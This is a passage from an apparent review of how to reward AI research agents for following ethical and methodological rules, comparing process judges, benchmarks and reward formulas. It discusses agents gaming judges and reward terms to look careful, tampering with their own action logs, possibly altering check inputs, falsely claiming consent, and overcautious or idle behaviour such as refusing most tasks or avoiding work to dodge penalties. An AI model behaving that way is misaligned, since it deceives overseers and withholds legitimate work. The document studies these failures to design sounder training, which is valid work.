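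Those existing PRMs also penalized harmless exploration, such as guessing a column name and looking up the right one after an error message. DataPRM therefore gives 1 for a sound step, 0 for a mistake that ruins the attempt and 0.5 for a mistake the agent can correct. This resembles the allowance for honest error in the US rules, but it depends on whether the agent can recover, not on what it intended. An agent that opens the wrong patient's file can go on to open the right one, but this doesn't undo the breach of the patient's privacy.

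The developers trained DataPRM on more than 7,000 examples labelled by other language models, and human experts checked the categories of error. In a sample of 100 labels, people agreed with the models 86% of the time. On DABStep, a data-analysis benchmark, using DataPRM to choose among 16 attempts at each task gave the right answer 40.9% of the time. Taking the most common answer gave 38.0%, and using a Math-Shepherd PRM, trained on mathematics, gave 28.2%. The ability to run code against the data accounted for only about one percentage point of DataPRM's result.

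The team also used DataPRM to train a 7-billion-parameter agent, which scored 78.7% on one benchmark and 64.8% on another and beat the same model trained on outcome rewards alone. If DataPRM's score for the last step disagrees with whether the answer was right, the training program replaces the score with the outcome. This would be a serious problem for ethical rules. In the marker search, the last step is the write-up, so a write-up that named a real marker but concealed ninety-nine analyses would get full marks for that step, whatever score the judge gave it.

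Naik and colleagues use a larger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and let it search the agent's files as well as the transcript. It reviews the work at regular intervals and once more at the end. For each criterion, it estimates the probability that the agent complied and how relevant the criterion is at that stage, since a requirement for a final report, for example, does not apply at the start of a project. The agent gets feedback only on relevant criteria with a compliance probability below 0.6. When the judge could not run code, the agent's average leaderboard percentile, counting its best attempt at each task, fell from 69.0 to 63.0 on the easier tasks and from 36.1 to 31.8 on the harder ones, though the second drop could be chance.

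In the same set-up, the agent did worse with DataPRM than with no supervision, with an average percentile of 54.6 on the easier tasks compared with 60.8. Naik's team were testing a rival to their own method, but the result is a reason to doubt that a judge trained on one kind of analysis will be reliable on another. They also didn't train the agent. Their judge only gave it advice as it worked, so the study doesn't show what would happen if the agent learned to produce work that the judge rates highly.

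They also generated most of their criteria automatically, by asking a model what explained the difference between attempts in the top and bottom quarters of the leaderboard. This is a sensible way to find good methods, but it works poorly for ethical rules. In the marker search, attempts that added records without consent would tend to be in the top quarter, so the procedure could well make larger samples a criterion. Criteria for outcome-neutral rules have to come from the guidelines or from people who know them.

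*BiomniBench* (2026) contains 100 biomedical data-analysis tasks, each based on a published paper. Experts wrote a separate rubric for each task, often with an author of the original paper. A judge scores the whole trajectory, not just the final answer, because a right answer may come from memory or luck, and a valid analysis may produce an answer that differs from the reference. The agents were good at basing claims on real sources but weaker at choosing methods, interpreting the biology and reasoning scientifically. Scores depended more on the software around the model than on the model's generation.

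Phylo, the company behind the benchmark, groups the criteria under five headings: data handling, choice of methods, statistical rigour, reliability of sources and chain of reasoning. None covers consent or authorised access. In an early version with fifteen tasks, senior scientists from large drug companies scored 68.5 out of 100 and junior scientists scored 48.5. Phylo's own agent scored 65.0, but the company sells that agent and calls the figures preliminary.

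The human scores matter because a conditional reward needs a pass mark. If the agent had to satisfy every criterion in such a rubric, most senior scientists would presumably fail too. But a pass mark of 65 would not work for consent, because an agent could use stolen records and still pass if its statistics were excellent. A rubric that includes both kinds of criteria has to separate those that every attempt must meet from those that describe better work.

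### Human review

Human reviewers can work from the same transcript and files, and can ask for whatever is missing. An ethics committee can question the researchers, consult a specialist, approve a study on conditions nobody had proposed, or notice that a rule makes no sense in a particular case. But human reviewers are slow, get tired and disagree with each other.

People can't review every attempt during training. Ma's runs each made 60 updates to the policy with six attempts per task, so each run produced at least 360 attempts of up to ten steps. At half an hour per attempt, a reviewer would need at least 180 hours. Even having a leading commercial model score every step would have been too slow and expensive, so Ma trained a small judge instead.

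It makes more sense to use people where their decisions apply to many attempts, such as in writing the criteria, labeling examples for a judge, settling disputed cases and examining a sample of the verdicts. It also helps to have people review the check itself. When Phylo investigated why agents failed BixBench questions, it found that many of the failures came from faults in the benchmark, such as ambiguous questions or wrong reference answers. Its own agent scored 52.2% on the full benchmark and 88.7% on fifty questions that experts had reviewed and, where necessary, corrected. Some of the rise may come from which questions Phylo kept, but an agent trained on the unreviewed version would have lost rewards for many good answers.

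### The record behind the verdict

A transcript contains the agent's actions and claims and what the software returned, while the working files contain what the agent produced. Naik and colleagues describe an agent that had to sort 158,538 voice recordings into twelve commands. A wrong file path made every recording load as silence, and the agent labelled them all "unknown". The transcript showed no error, but the judge opened the predictions file, found identical probabilities for every recording and traced the cause.

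The files alone are not enough either. When Naik's team collected typical faults and good habits from earlier attempts, 344 of the 564 faults were visible only in the transcript, while 235 of the 342 good habits were visible in the files. For example, a finished table does not show how many other tables the agent deleted. For the marker search, the checker would also need records from outside the agent's workspace, including a network log and the hospital's log of which patient records the agent opened.

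The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed why the agent must not control any of this, since agents there put a great deal of effort into tampering with logs of their own actions. In September 2026 OpenAI advised developers to store transcripts so that nobody can alter them. A common technique is to give each log entry a fingerprint calculated from its content and from the previous fingerprint,

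$$h_i = H(e_i, h_{i-1}),$$

where $e_i$ is the entry and $H$ is a function whose output changes unpredictably with any change to its input. Altering an old entry then changes every later fingerprint. An agent that controlled the logging machine could recalculate them all, so a separate system has to keep copies of the fingerprints.

Protected storage stops later edits, but it doesn't make the entries true or complete. If the agent writes "consent confirmed" without checking, the log will preserve the false statement. The log will also have no entry for any code the agent finds a way to run outside the monitored environment.

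The checker also needs protection from the agent. Naik's judge can read the agent's files but not change them, which prevents it from damaging the work. For a compliance check, it is even more important that the agent can't edit the criteria or the verdict. In Ma's system, the agent's code isn't isolated from the rest of the process. This was tolerable for small, controlled experiments, but in principle a policy could learn to change the checks' inputs.

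### Training on checks of scientific validity

Ma also used the checks to train a 14-billion-parameter data-analysis model. The training tasks used two public gene-activity datasets. In the easiest, the agent had to count the cells that passed two quality filters. In the harder ones, it had to count the genes whose activity differed significantly between two groups, after correcting for multiple tests. A fixed program had computed the right answers. The prompt specified the question, the groups and the type of test, but left normalisation and other preparation to the agent.

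Ma compared three types of reward. The outcome reward depended only on the final answer. A second version added three general checks: whether the code ran, whether it used the real data and whether it produced an output. The validity reward used those general checks and the six in the table above. After each step, the agent received 0.2 times the average of its check scores, in addition to the reward for the final answer. Ma also tried replacing the coded checks with learned judges, one trained on examples of valid and invalid biology and the other on general data analysis. Ma ran each version three times with different random seeds and tested the policy on 24 separate tasks.

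| Reward | Success at start | Best test | Success at end | Updates with a training signal, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 12.5% | 55.6% | 38.9% | 37 |
| Execution checks | 22.2% | 50.0% | 20.8% | 60 |
| Validity checks, written code | 26.4% | 44.4% | 33.3% | 60 |
| Validity checks, learned judge | 15.3% | 52.8% | 36.1% | 60 |
| Execution checks, learned judge (faulty) | 29.2% | 54.2% | 36.1% | 41 |

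Ma emphasises that validity checks finished ahead of execution checks, by 33% to 21% on average, and did so in all three runs. With 24 test tasks, however, that is an average of eight solved tasks against five. All the versions started from the same model, yet their starting scores ranged from 12.5% to 29.2%, a bigger gap than the final one between validity and execution checks. Scores rose by 26 points with the outcome reward and by 7 with the coded validity checks.

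With the learned validity judge, success rose from 15% to 53% after 20 updates in all three runs, then fell back to 36% by update 60. Ma thinks the policy over-optimised, meaning it kept raising the judge's score after this had stopped helping with the task. Adding up the rewards from each step may have contributed, since an agent that takes ten approved steps gets twice as much reward from the judge as one that takes five. But the outcome version, which had no judge, also finished far below its best test result, so some of the fall may be noise.

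The clearest benefit was more useful updates. In group-relative training, the policy learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, because no attempt scores above the average. This happened so often on the harder tasks that the outcome version had a training signal in only 37 of its 60 updates. Step scores differ even among failed attempts, so the versions with working checks had a signal in every update. The additional useful updates did not lead to more solved tasks here, as the outcome version still finished highest.

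Ma then tested the trained policies on 41 BiomniBench tasks, using a different judge from the benchmark's usual one. The original model met 22% of the criteria and the outcome version 25%. The figure was 45% with execution checks, 48% with coded validity checks and 52% with the learned validity judge. It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from the content of the checks. The policy trained with the faulty judge still met 43% of the criteria, even though that judge returned no usable score 98% of the time and so gave almost no feedback on process. Results also varied widely between runs.

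The learned judge was more convincing when used to choose among finished attempts. Picking one of eight attempts at random solved 18% of the tasks, and picking the one the judge scored highest solved 46%. At least one of the eight was right in 67% of the tasks.

Almost everything the project's six checks look for can change the answer, which limits what the project can show about ethical conditions, and more test tasks would not remove that limit. For example, an agent that skips the correction for multiple tests will usually report too many genes, which the outcome reward already penalises. DataPRM and *BiomniBench* also concentrate on methodological validity, which is only one part of research ethics. Task success would be the wrong measure for an outcome-neutral rule such as consent, so an experiment would have to count violations. Ma reports something close to this for statistical errors,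 with a rate of 0.027 under the coded validity checks and 0.038 under the outcome reward. Both rates are low, and the difference is small.

### Whether a better paper means better conduct

*SafeScientist* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses ethics more directly. Its system plans research on risky topics and writes it up. One part screens requests, and others monitor the discussion between agents and their use of simulated laboratory tools. An ethics reviewer then has the draft revised before release, applying norms from two computer science conferences, ACL and NeurIPS. On 20 tasks in each of six scientific fields, the papers' average ethical score was 44.4% higher after this revision.

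The comparison is between two versions of a text based on the same work. In the marker search, a reviewer might get the agent to add a paragraph on privacy and a frank list of limitations. The paper would deserve a better score, but the agent would still have used records without consent. The agent might even add a false claim that the patients had agreed, which would make the paper worse than the original draft.

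Reporting is a partial exception, because the conduct being judged is what the paper says. If the agent revises the paper to include ninety-nine analyses that the draft left out, it then complies with the rule. But a reviewer who sees only the draft cannot know those analyses exist.

Another of the system's safety scores came mostly from refusals. On 20 biology tasks, the version with the strictest screening scored 4.83 out of 5 for safety, compared with 2.45 for an older system, but it refused 90% of the tasks, and each refusal counted as a 5. The two papers it did write must therefore have averaged about 3.3, the same as the version without screening. For these comparisons, Zhu and colleagues had the systems do only the literature review and writing, without experiments.

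The monitor for laboratory tools comes closer to testing conduct because it checks the settings an agent chooses for an instrument against rules that define dangerous values. With malicious instructions, the share of safe tool calls rose from 5.8% to 47.5% when the monitor was on. With ordinary instructions, it rose only from 43.3% to 50.0%. The instruments were simulated, but choosing a dangerous setting is an action that a checker can observe, however it is later described in the paper.

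### Unclear rules and who settles them

Whoever turns a vague guideline into a precise check makes an ethical decision. Phylo found a minor example of this in BixBench, where it was unclear whether a question about "benign" genetic variants included "likely benign" ones. Both readings were reasonable, but the scoring program accepted only one. A similar choice about the scope of consent would affect patients, and an ethics committee might never review it because it was made in code.

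Rules can also conflict. Full reporting may require the agent to publish a result for a subgroup so small that readers could identify a patient. A patient may withdraw consent after her data have entered a transcript that nobody can alter. Developers could avoid the second problem by planning in advance for the transcript to store a reference to the record instead of the record itself. The Declaration of Helsinki gives some guidance on the first, because it ranks the rights and interests of participants above the production of knowledge. Without such a ranking, an agent that had to comply with every rule would be unable to earn its reward when rules conflict. Developers could let the agent stop and ask a person, and count that as compliance.

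No list of rules will be complete. Naik and colleagues let their judge add criteria as it encountered new problems, such as a ban on negative predictions for the time until an earthquake. Over four sets of runs, the judge made 177 additions, one update and no removals. A research guideline that grew like this would soon contain rules nobody had approved. If the judge added rules during training, the same conduct could pass early on and fail later. It seems safer to have the judge propose new rules and let people adopt them between training runs.

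In these projects the developers mostly chose the conditions themselves. Ma wrote the six checks alone, which is reasonable for statistical methods in a course project. Zhu's team applied computer science norms to physics, chemistry and medicine. *BiomniBench* involved researchers who wrote the original studies, who know the science but have no special authority to speak for patients. In medical research, that authority already rests with ethics committees, which the Declaration of Helsinki requires to be independent of the researchers and sponsors.

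A committee could settle many of the judgements before the agent begins. For the marker search, it could approve a list of patient records, a purpose and a set of permitted systems, and the hospital could put these into a file that the agent can't change. A check that the approval exists and covers each query would then replace the vague question of whether a use is proportionate. To go beyond the list, the agent would have to stop and return to the committee. Few committees could answer quickly enough during a training run, so developers would need to prepare many approved and refused cases in advance, using invented patients.

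## Combining the verdict on the process with the reward for the result

The developer has to combine two answers, one from the compliance check and one from the test of the result, into a single reward. The formula affects what the agent learns even if both answers are always right. That case is the simplest to work through, although real checks miss some violations and raise false alarms.

### Four formulas and four kinds of attempt

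Let $O$ be 1 if an attempt reached the desired result and 0 otherwise. Let $C$ be 1 if the attempt followed every guideline and 0 otherwise, and let $V$ be the number of violations.

The strict condition multiplies the two verdicts,

$$R = O \times C,$$

so the agent earns a reward only for a success that broke no rules. A penalty instead subtracts a fixed price $\lambda$ for each violation,

$$R = O - \lambda V,$$

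and a weighted sum gives separate credit for the result and for compliance,

$$R = wO + (1-w)C,$$

with $w$ between 0 and 1.

Constrained optimisation starts from a limit instead of a price. The developer decides how many violations per attempt are acceptable on average, say $d$, and looks for the policy with the most successes among those that stay within the limit. The usual method is a penalty with an adjustable price, or multiplier. After each batch of attempts, the training program sets

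$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta(\bar V - d)\bigr),$$

where $\bar V$ is the average number of violations in the batch and $\eta$ controls how fast the price moves. With a limit of 0.05, an average of 0.375 and $\eta = 0.1$, the price goes up by 0.0325. It keeps rising until the violations fall to the limit, and comes down again if they fall below it.

The table gives the reward for each kind of attempt, assuming that a violating attempt breaks one rule once.

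| Formula | Compliant success | Compliant failure | Violating success | Violating failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Strict condition | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Constrained optimisation, once λ has reached 1.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

The strict condition ensures that no success can make up for a violation, and the developer doesn't have to set the size of a penalty. But it gives the same zero to a compliant failure and a violating success. In the marker search, an honest study that found nothing would earn the same reward as a real marker found in stolen records. Once the agent has broken a rule, further violations don't lower its reward, so after opening one patient's record without consent, it could open ten thousand more with no further penalty. The condition also gives the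 agent no incentive to follow the rules when success is impossible. An agent with no marker to report, for example, earns no reward for listing all its analyses.

If each violating attempt has exactly one violation, then $V = 1 - C$, and the weighted sum is the same as a penalty with $\lambda = (1-w)/w$, apart from a constant and a change of scale. The constant makes no difference in group-relative training, which subtracts the group's average. The two formulas differ when some violating attempts have more violations than others, because $V$ increases with each violation but $C$ is 0 whether there is one or fifty.

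An agent can still gain from a violation if the penalty $\lambda$ is too small. Adding records without consent raised the chance of success in the marker search from 50% to 79%, so the violation increases the average reward whenever $\lambda$ is below 0.29. Skipping the correction for 100 tests raised the chance from about 25% to 80%, so deterring it would take a penalty above 0.55. Developers seldom know these figures beforehand, but a multiplier that adjusts automatically can reach a sufficient penalty. The limit on the violation rate is harder to justify. A limit of 0.05 accepts one violation in every twenty attempts, which may be tolerable for a late plan but seems strange for patient consent. With a limit of zero, the penalty can only rise, and a very high penalty can make an agent avoid the work altogether.

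### Rewarding good process only when the answer is right

Several systems from 2026 reverse the condition and reward good process only if the answer is right. If both verdicts were yes-or-no, this would be the same formula, because $O \times C$ equals $C \times O$. The results differ here because the process score is graded and seldom zero.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *HaPRL*, trained agents to answer questions about large, detailed images by repeatedly choosing a region and zooming in. An agent may look in the wrong places and still guess correctly, and an outcome reward gives that guess the same reward as a correct answer from a careful search. The team recorded how people searched the images for 1,104 questions, including their mouse movements. A judge model compares each of the agent's searches with the human one and scores it from 0 to 1. The reward is this score if the answer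 is right and zero otherwise.

On one hard benchmark, outcome rewards raised accuracy by 28.6% while the judged quality of the searches behind correct answers fell by 8.4%. Averaged over six benchmarks, however, search quality barely changed under outcome rewards, from 81.99 to 82.08, and it reached 84.77 with HaPRL. HaPRL's agents also gave more correct answers in all 24 combinations of model and benchmark.

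Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, use a similar rule for reasoning problems with images. A program compares the intermediate results in a solution with those of a reference solution, so training needs no judge. The reward is

$$R = 0.10F + 0.25\,O + 0.75\,O\,P\,(1 + 0.15K),$$

where $F$ is 1 if the format is correct, $P$ is the proportion of steps that match the reference, and $K$ is 1 if the last step agrees with the reported answer. In the correct format, a right answer with no matching steps earns 0.35, and one with every step matching earns about 1.21. A wrong answer earns 0.10 however good the earlier steps were.

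This arrangement is used because an agent can often collect points for good process without doing the task. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a question-answering agent with access to a search tool. Its reward was a weighted sum of correctness and four other terms, which encouraged grounding in the retrieved passages and discouraged excessive, repeated or malformed searches. By about step 1,000, the training score had reached roughly 0.50, but exact matches on held-out questions had fallen from about 26.8% to 19.9% as the agent learned to appear careful. Verma's solution was to multiply the four other terms by a function of correctness, so that they count for nothing when the answer is completely wrong.

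A version without this gate still trained but did worse. The results come from one developer's runs, and two evaluations of the best agent measured its accuracy at 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma reports this discrepancy and relies only on the ranking.

All three systems reward good process because it leads to right answers, so they lose little by ignoring good process in failed attempts. Ethical rules serve a purpose other than getting right answers. If a developer replaced $P$ with compliance in StructReward's formula, a successful attempt that broke the rules would earn 0.35, while a failed attempt that followed them would earn 0.10. HaPRL's training program runs the process judge only on right answers, so it would not check failed attempts for violations. HaPRL's graded score would also have to be zero whenever the agent breaks a rule it must never break.

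### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Developers who reward intermediate steps usually want to speed up learning without changing which policy is best. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of step reward with this guarantee, called potential-based shaping. The developer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, where the state describes the agent's situation at that point. A step from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns an additional

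$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

When the training program adds up these rewards over an attempt of $T$ steps, each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

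Developers normally set the potential of every final state to zero. Every attempt from the same starting point then earns the same total shaping reward, $-\Phi(s_0)$. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that individual steps around a loop can still earn positive shaping rewards, but no policy can raise its total by looping. This protects against an agent that repeats approved steps to collect more credit.

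The same property makes potential-based shaping useless for enforcing a consent rule. Suppose the developer sets the potential at 0 while the agent has used only permitted records and at −0.5 after it has used forbidden ones, with $\gamma = 1$. Opening the forbidden records lowers the agent's reward by 0.5, but the agent regains that 0.5 when the attempt ends and the potential returns to zero. Its shaping rewards add up to the same total as in an attempt that followed the rule, and it keeps the better chance of success that the forbidden records gave it.

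The developer could keep the penalty from being cancelled by leaving the final potential at −0.5 for violators. That would work, but it is the ordinary penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$, so the guarantee that the best policy stays the same no longer applies. *Robusta* (2021) restates the other half of the 1999 theorem, that any step reward without the potential-based form changes the best policy in at least some environments. When following a rule makes success less likely, the penalty is meant to change the best policy.

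An agent can follow some rules without reducing its outcome reward. Honest and selective reporting, for example, can earn the same outcome reward. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that potential-based shaping preserves the order of returns for all policies. Shaping therefore can't separate honest from selective reporting, because two policies that were tied remain tied.

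Other process rewards can break such a tie without reducing success. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) prove in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* that a process reward preserves outcome-optimal behaviour if and only if every action that is optimal under the process reward is also optimal for the outcome. A bonus for full reporting can meet this condition because it only decides between equally successful policies. An effective reward for respecting consent can't meet it when using forbidden records would improve the agent's chances of success, so the developer has to accept fewer successes.

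### Eight attempts at one task

Group-relative training makes the choice of formula more important, because only reward differences within a group affect training. Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at the marker search. Three succeed, all by using records without consent, and five follow the rules and find nothing. With an outcome reward, the group's average is 0.375. The table shows how far the reward for each kind of attempt is above or below the group's average under four formulas.

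| Formula | Three violating successes | Five compliant failures |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | +0.625 | −0.375 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.5 | +0.3125 | −0.1875 |
| Strict condition | 0 | 0 |
| Strict condition, minus 0.5 for a violating attempt | −0.3125 | +0.1875 |

The outcome reward reinforces the violations and discourages the honest attempts. With the ordinary penalty, this effect is half as strong. A penalty of 0.5 would be enough to offset the violators' advantage on average if honest attempts succeeded half the time. Here none succeeded, so only a penalty above 1 would bring the violators' reward below the average.

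The strict condition gives eight zeros, so the policy learns nothing from the rewards in this group and is as likely to steal records next time as it was before. *VeriGate* points out that the update may still change the policy, since many training programs also pull the policy back towards an earlier reference model, even when the rewards are equal.

Subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each violating attempt restores a useful signal. Those attempts now score −0.5, the others score zero, and the average is −0.1875. Training therefore makes the violations less likely even though no attempt received a positive reward.

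Many training programs also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In this example, that turns the figures in the last row into about −1.29 and +0.77, and the results would be the same for a penalty of 0.5 or 0.01. If only the penalty distinguishes the attempts, reducing it does not weaken its effect. *StructReward* limits the problem in extreme cases by leaving out groups whose standard deviation is below 0.0001.

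### Strict conditions early in training

Groups full of zeros are common at the start of training, before the agent has learned either the task or the rules. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of earning a reward of 1 and otherwise earns 0, the chance that all $G$ attempts in a group receive the same reward is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

Suppose an untrained agent succeeds in 10% of its attempts. With an outcome reward and groups of eight, 43% of groups give no signal. Now suppose the agent follows each of the five rules 70% of the time, independently of the others and of its success. It follows all five in only 17% of attempts, so it earns the conditional reward in 1.7% of them, and 87% of groups give no signal. Even more groups would give no signal if following the rules made success less likely.

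Ordinary mathematics training already has this difficulty. *VeriGate* reports that a small model earned no reward on 82.9% of the problems in one difficult set, and still earned none on 78.2% after a full pass of training. Its method uses process scores only in groups where every attempt fails, and relies on the final answer in all others. That would be a mistake for ethical rules. In the eight-attempt example, some attempts succeeded, so the training program would ignore the process and reinforce the violations.

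Verma also warns against making rewards depend on conditions that the agent almost never satisfies. A rule that rewards only correct answers stops the agent from earning points for answers that merely look good, but if nearly every answer is wrong, the rule also withholds the rewards the agent could have learned from. Verma suggests training the agent on good examples first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier tasks.

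Verma also prefers a smooth gate to one that is either open or closed. The gate is $f$ multiplied by the logistic function of $f$, where $f$ measures from 0 to 1 how much the agent's answer overlaps with the right one. Its value is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for an overlap of one half and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Verma says this keeps the reward differentiable, but group-relative training never differentiates the reward, so the benefit presumably comes from the intermediate values. The book is inconsistent on this point, because a later table credits a "hard" gate with the success.

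A smooth gate is harder to defend when the condition is ethical, because an agent that followed four of five rules but used stolen data might still get 80% of the reward. It seems better to keep the ethical condition strict and give partial credit for the result, such as for preparing a usable dataset from permitted records. Easier tasks would also help. If compliant attempts succeed fairly often, the agent receives both rewards and zeros under the strict condition and can learn from the difference.

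### Penalties and the inaction trap

The table doesn't show that the combined formula in the eight-attempt example can reward an attempt that did no research. One of the five compliant attempts may have opened no data, run no tests and simply written that it found no marker. It would still get +0.1875, the same as a careful study that found nothing.

Idleness can score better than honest work. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds 4% of the time and accidentally breaks a rule 10% of the time. If each success earns 1 and each violation loses 0.5, honest attempts average 0.04 − 0.05 = −0.01, while idle attempts average zero. The policy can then fall into the inaction trap, where it avoids penalties by doing little or nothing.

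In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) studied how to avoid the trap while training agents to follow outcome-neutral rules. Li works at Pine AI, whose assistant makes phone calls and handles accounts for users. Such an assistant should not call outside business hours, keep calling someone who doesn't answer, or skip a bank's identity checks, even when that would settle the matter faster.

The method keeps the outcome reward, which applies to the whole attempt, and adds a rule engine, a fixed program that checks each action and the situation just before it. If the action breaks a rule, the program penalizes the words or commands that made up the action. If the action fulfils an outstanding duty, such as reading a file before overwriting it, the program adds a credit.

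The training program scales the outcome rewards and the rule engine's scores separately before combining them, so that the outcome reward doesn't outweigh the rarer penalties. In the eight-attempt example, separate scaling gives the violating successes +1.29 for the outcome and −1.29 for the violation. If both scores applied to whole attempts with equal weight, they would cancel. Attaching the penalty only to the action that broke the rule lets the useful steps in a successful attempt keep their credit. Training then discourages the forbidden query itself only if the penalties have enough weight.

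Verma's search agent did worse with a similar separate scaling, because correctness no longer counted for more than avoiding repeated searches. This is compatible with Li and Shi's finding, since Verma's additional terms were meant to support correctness, whereas Li and Shi wanted their rules to hold regardless of the outcome.

### What the penalties changed

Li and Shi first used simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks. Agents had to check a precondition before acting, avoid repeating a request that had just been refused, and read a file before changing it. With outcome rewards alone, the agents learned to do the tasks but broke rules in nearly every episode. The full method cut violations almost to zero and kept task success high in models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

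They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on TerminalBench, where an agent issues real commands in an isolated computer environment. The rule engine penalised destructive commands, such as those that delete a directory tree or a database.

| Average over five runs | Outcome reward and penalties | Outcome reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 0.66 | 3.71 |
| Task success | 9.7% | 12.2% |
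| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |

The penalised agents did more work and caused much less damage, so they avoided the inaction trap. But both versions failed at about nine tasks in ten. The experiment shows that penalties can make a weak agent less destructive, but it doesn't show what happens when an agent is capable enough to profit from breaking a rule. Unlike the consent rule in the marker search, none of the rules in the simulated tasks seems to have blocked a much easier route to success. Li and Shi acknowledge the low success rate as a limitation. They also say that a coding agent carried out the planning, experiments and writing under their direction, which makes independent replication especially desirable.

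Another experiment shows that penalties can change a model's behaviour even when every attempt fails. Li and Shi trained an 8-billion-parameter model to repair software, which it essentially never managed. With outcome rewards alone, its behaviour did not change, staying at about 1.5 productive actions per episode. With credits and penalties, it made 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another. Some of that increase was bound to happen, because the credits rewarded running tests and making edits. The decline in penalised habits, such as repeating a failed command, is better evidence. Ma's process checks similarly helped by giving the training program a signal in every update. The additional signal did not lead to more solved tasks in either case.

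### How the penalties failed

The clearest case of the inaction trap comes from theorem proving. Li and Shi gave a 30-billion-parameter model a penalty for each proof step that produced an error and no reward for a finished proof. Success fell to zero in all three runs, because a model that attempts no steps makes no errors. When they added credits for completed duties, two of three runs still collapsed, and the third reached perfect success. The most consistent of the five signals they tried gave credit for progress only if the model eventually finished the proof.

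A result from customer service is more worrying for ethical rules. Li and Shi trained an airline agent with additional rewards for following generic rules, such as asking for confirmation before making a change, that had little to do with what the benchmark rewarded. Within a few updates, the agent stopped making the risky changes altogether. Rules taken from the airline's own procedures, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, did not have this effect, especially since Li and Shi phased out the additional rewards early. But even with these rules, the agent performed no better on average than with the outcome reward alone.

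Li and Shi conclude that the method works best when following the rules also helps with the task. Many research rules, including those on consent and full reporting, don't help with the task. The method can still work with such rules, as it did in their experiments with outcome-neutral rules, but it can also collapse, as it did with the airline agent.

An agent can also fail because it never tries the required step. Li and Shi built a task in which the agent had to read an access-control file and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but wrote nothing. The untrained model never read the access-control file, even when its instructions contained the rule. Methods that relied on rewards alone never solved the task, because a reward can only reinforce an action the model sometimes takes. After Li and Shi added a single demonstration,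 the agent succeeded on every held-out version.

In the marker search, an agent that never tries filing an analysis plan will never earn the credit for filing one. If the reward strictly requires compliance, the agent will also keep losing it, with no compliant attempt of its own to learn from. A few worked examples of compliant research may therefore help more at the start of training than a better reward.

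### Four rules for designing penalties

Li and Shi derive four design rules from these experiments:

1. Penalise specific actions that a program can verify, and never a lack of progress.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the corresponding correct action.
4. Make sure the policy sometimes takes the correct action, and choose a target that it can't fake.

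Despite the ban on penalising omissions, the developer can usually penalise an action that includes the omission, such as submitting a report that leaves out an analysis. This matters in research, where leaving out an analysis or a correction is a serious violation. In one of their tasks, Li and Shi similarly penalise the agent for submitting a change it hasn't tested.

Their advice against a learned judge rests partly on a small experiment in which a copy of the policy replaced the rule engine for finding violations. This judge caught every violation, but about 6% of the violations it reported were false. Agents trained with the rule engine ended with 0.38 violations per episode and a 33% success rate, while agents trained with the judge ended with about 0.94 violations per episode and no successes. However, there were only three runs, and the spread reported for the 33% success rate is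 what one perfect run and two complete failures would produce. A developer may still have to use a judge for an ethical rule that no program can verify.

In the full method, Li and Shi also gradually remove the credits and penalties once the agent reliably follows the rules, partly because keeping them can lead to long, overcautious episodes. Removing them would be risky in the marker search, because the outcome reward would again favour the agent that used forbidden records, and further training could make an agent that had learned to follow the rules stop following them. If the developer intends to keep training on outcomes, it seems safer to keep the ethical condition.

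### Graded and binary signals

A count of violations treats them all alike. *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares a reward based on such a count with a graded one. The agent has to bring overloaded lines in a simulated power grid back within their limits over several steps. The graded reward gives the most credit for ending an overload and some credit for reducing one, and it subtracts points if a line that stays overloaded gets worse. The count reward depends only on how many overloads the agent has ended. A binary signal indicates only whether a step is acceptable.

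The team measured how often each reward failed to rank the better of two actions higher. On the pairs of acceptable steps they compared, the graded reward never failed, the count failed 25% of the time, and the binary signal always failed because it gives every acceptable step the same score. Across all legal actions, the error rates were 4% for the graded reward, 19% for the count and 63% for the binary signal.

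They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model with three rewards, while a safety gate blocked harmful actions, and tested it without the gate.

| Training reward | Scenarios recovered without the gate |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 77.8% |
| Graded severity | 84.4% |
| Verdict of pass, safe progress or fail | 73.3% |
| Count of violations | 66.7% |

Only the graded reward left the model better than it had been before training. The improvement was modest, although the model recovered 14 of 15 new scenarios, compared with 9 for the original. Ending the violations was itself the task in this experiment, so the outcome and the process did not conflict. The experiment therefore did not test whether a graded reward would lead an agent to give up a profitable violation.

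Still, the penalty part of a conditional reward could usefully depend on severity. When every attempt in a group uses forbidden records, a yes-or-no penalty is the same for all of them. A penalty that grows with the number of patients affected would be larger for an attempt that opened ten thousand records than for one that opened ten, so training could begin to reduce the harm before any attempt fully complied. Under the strict condition, neither attempt would receive the reward for the result.

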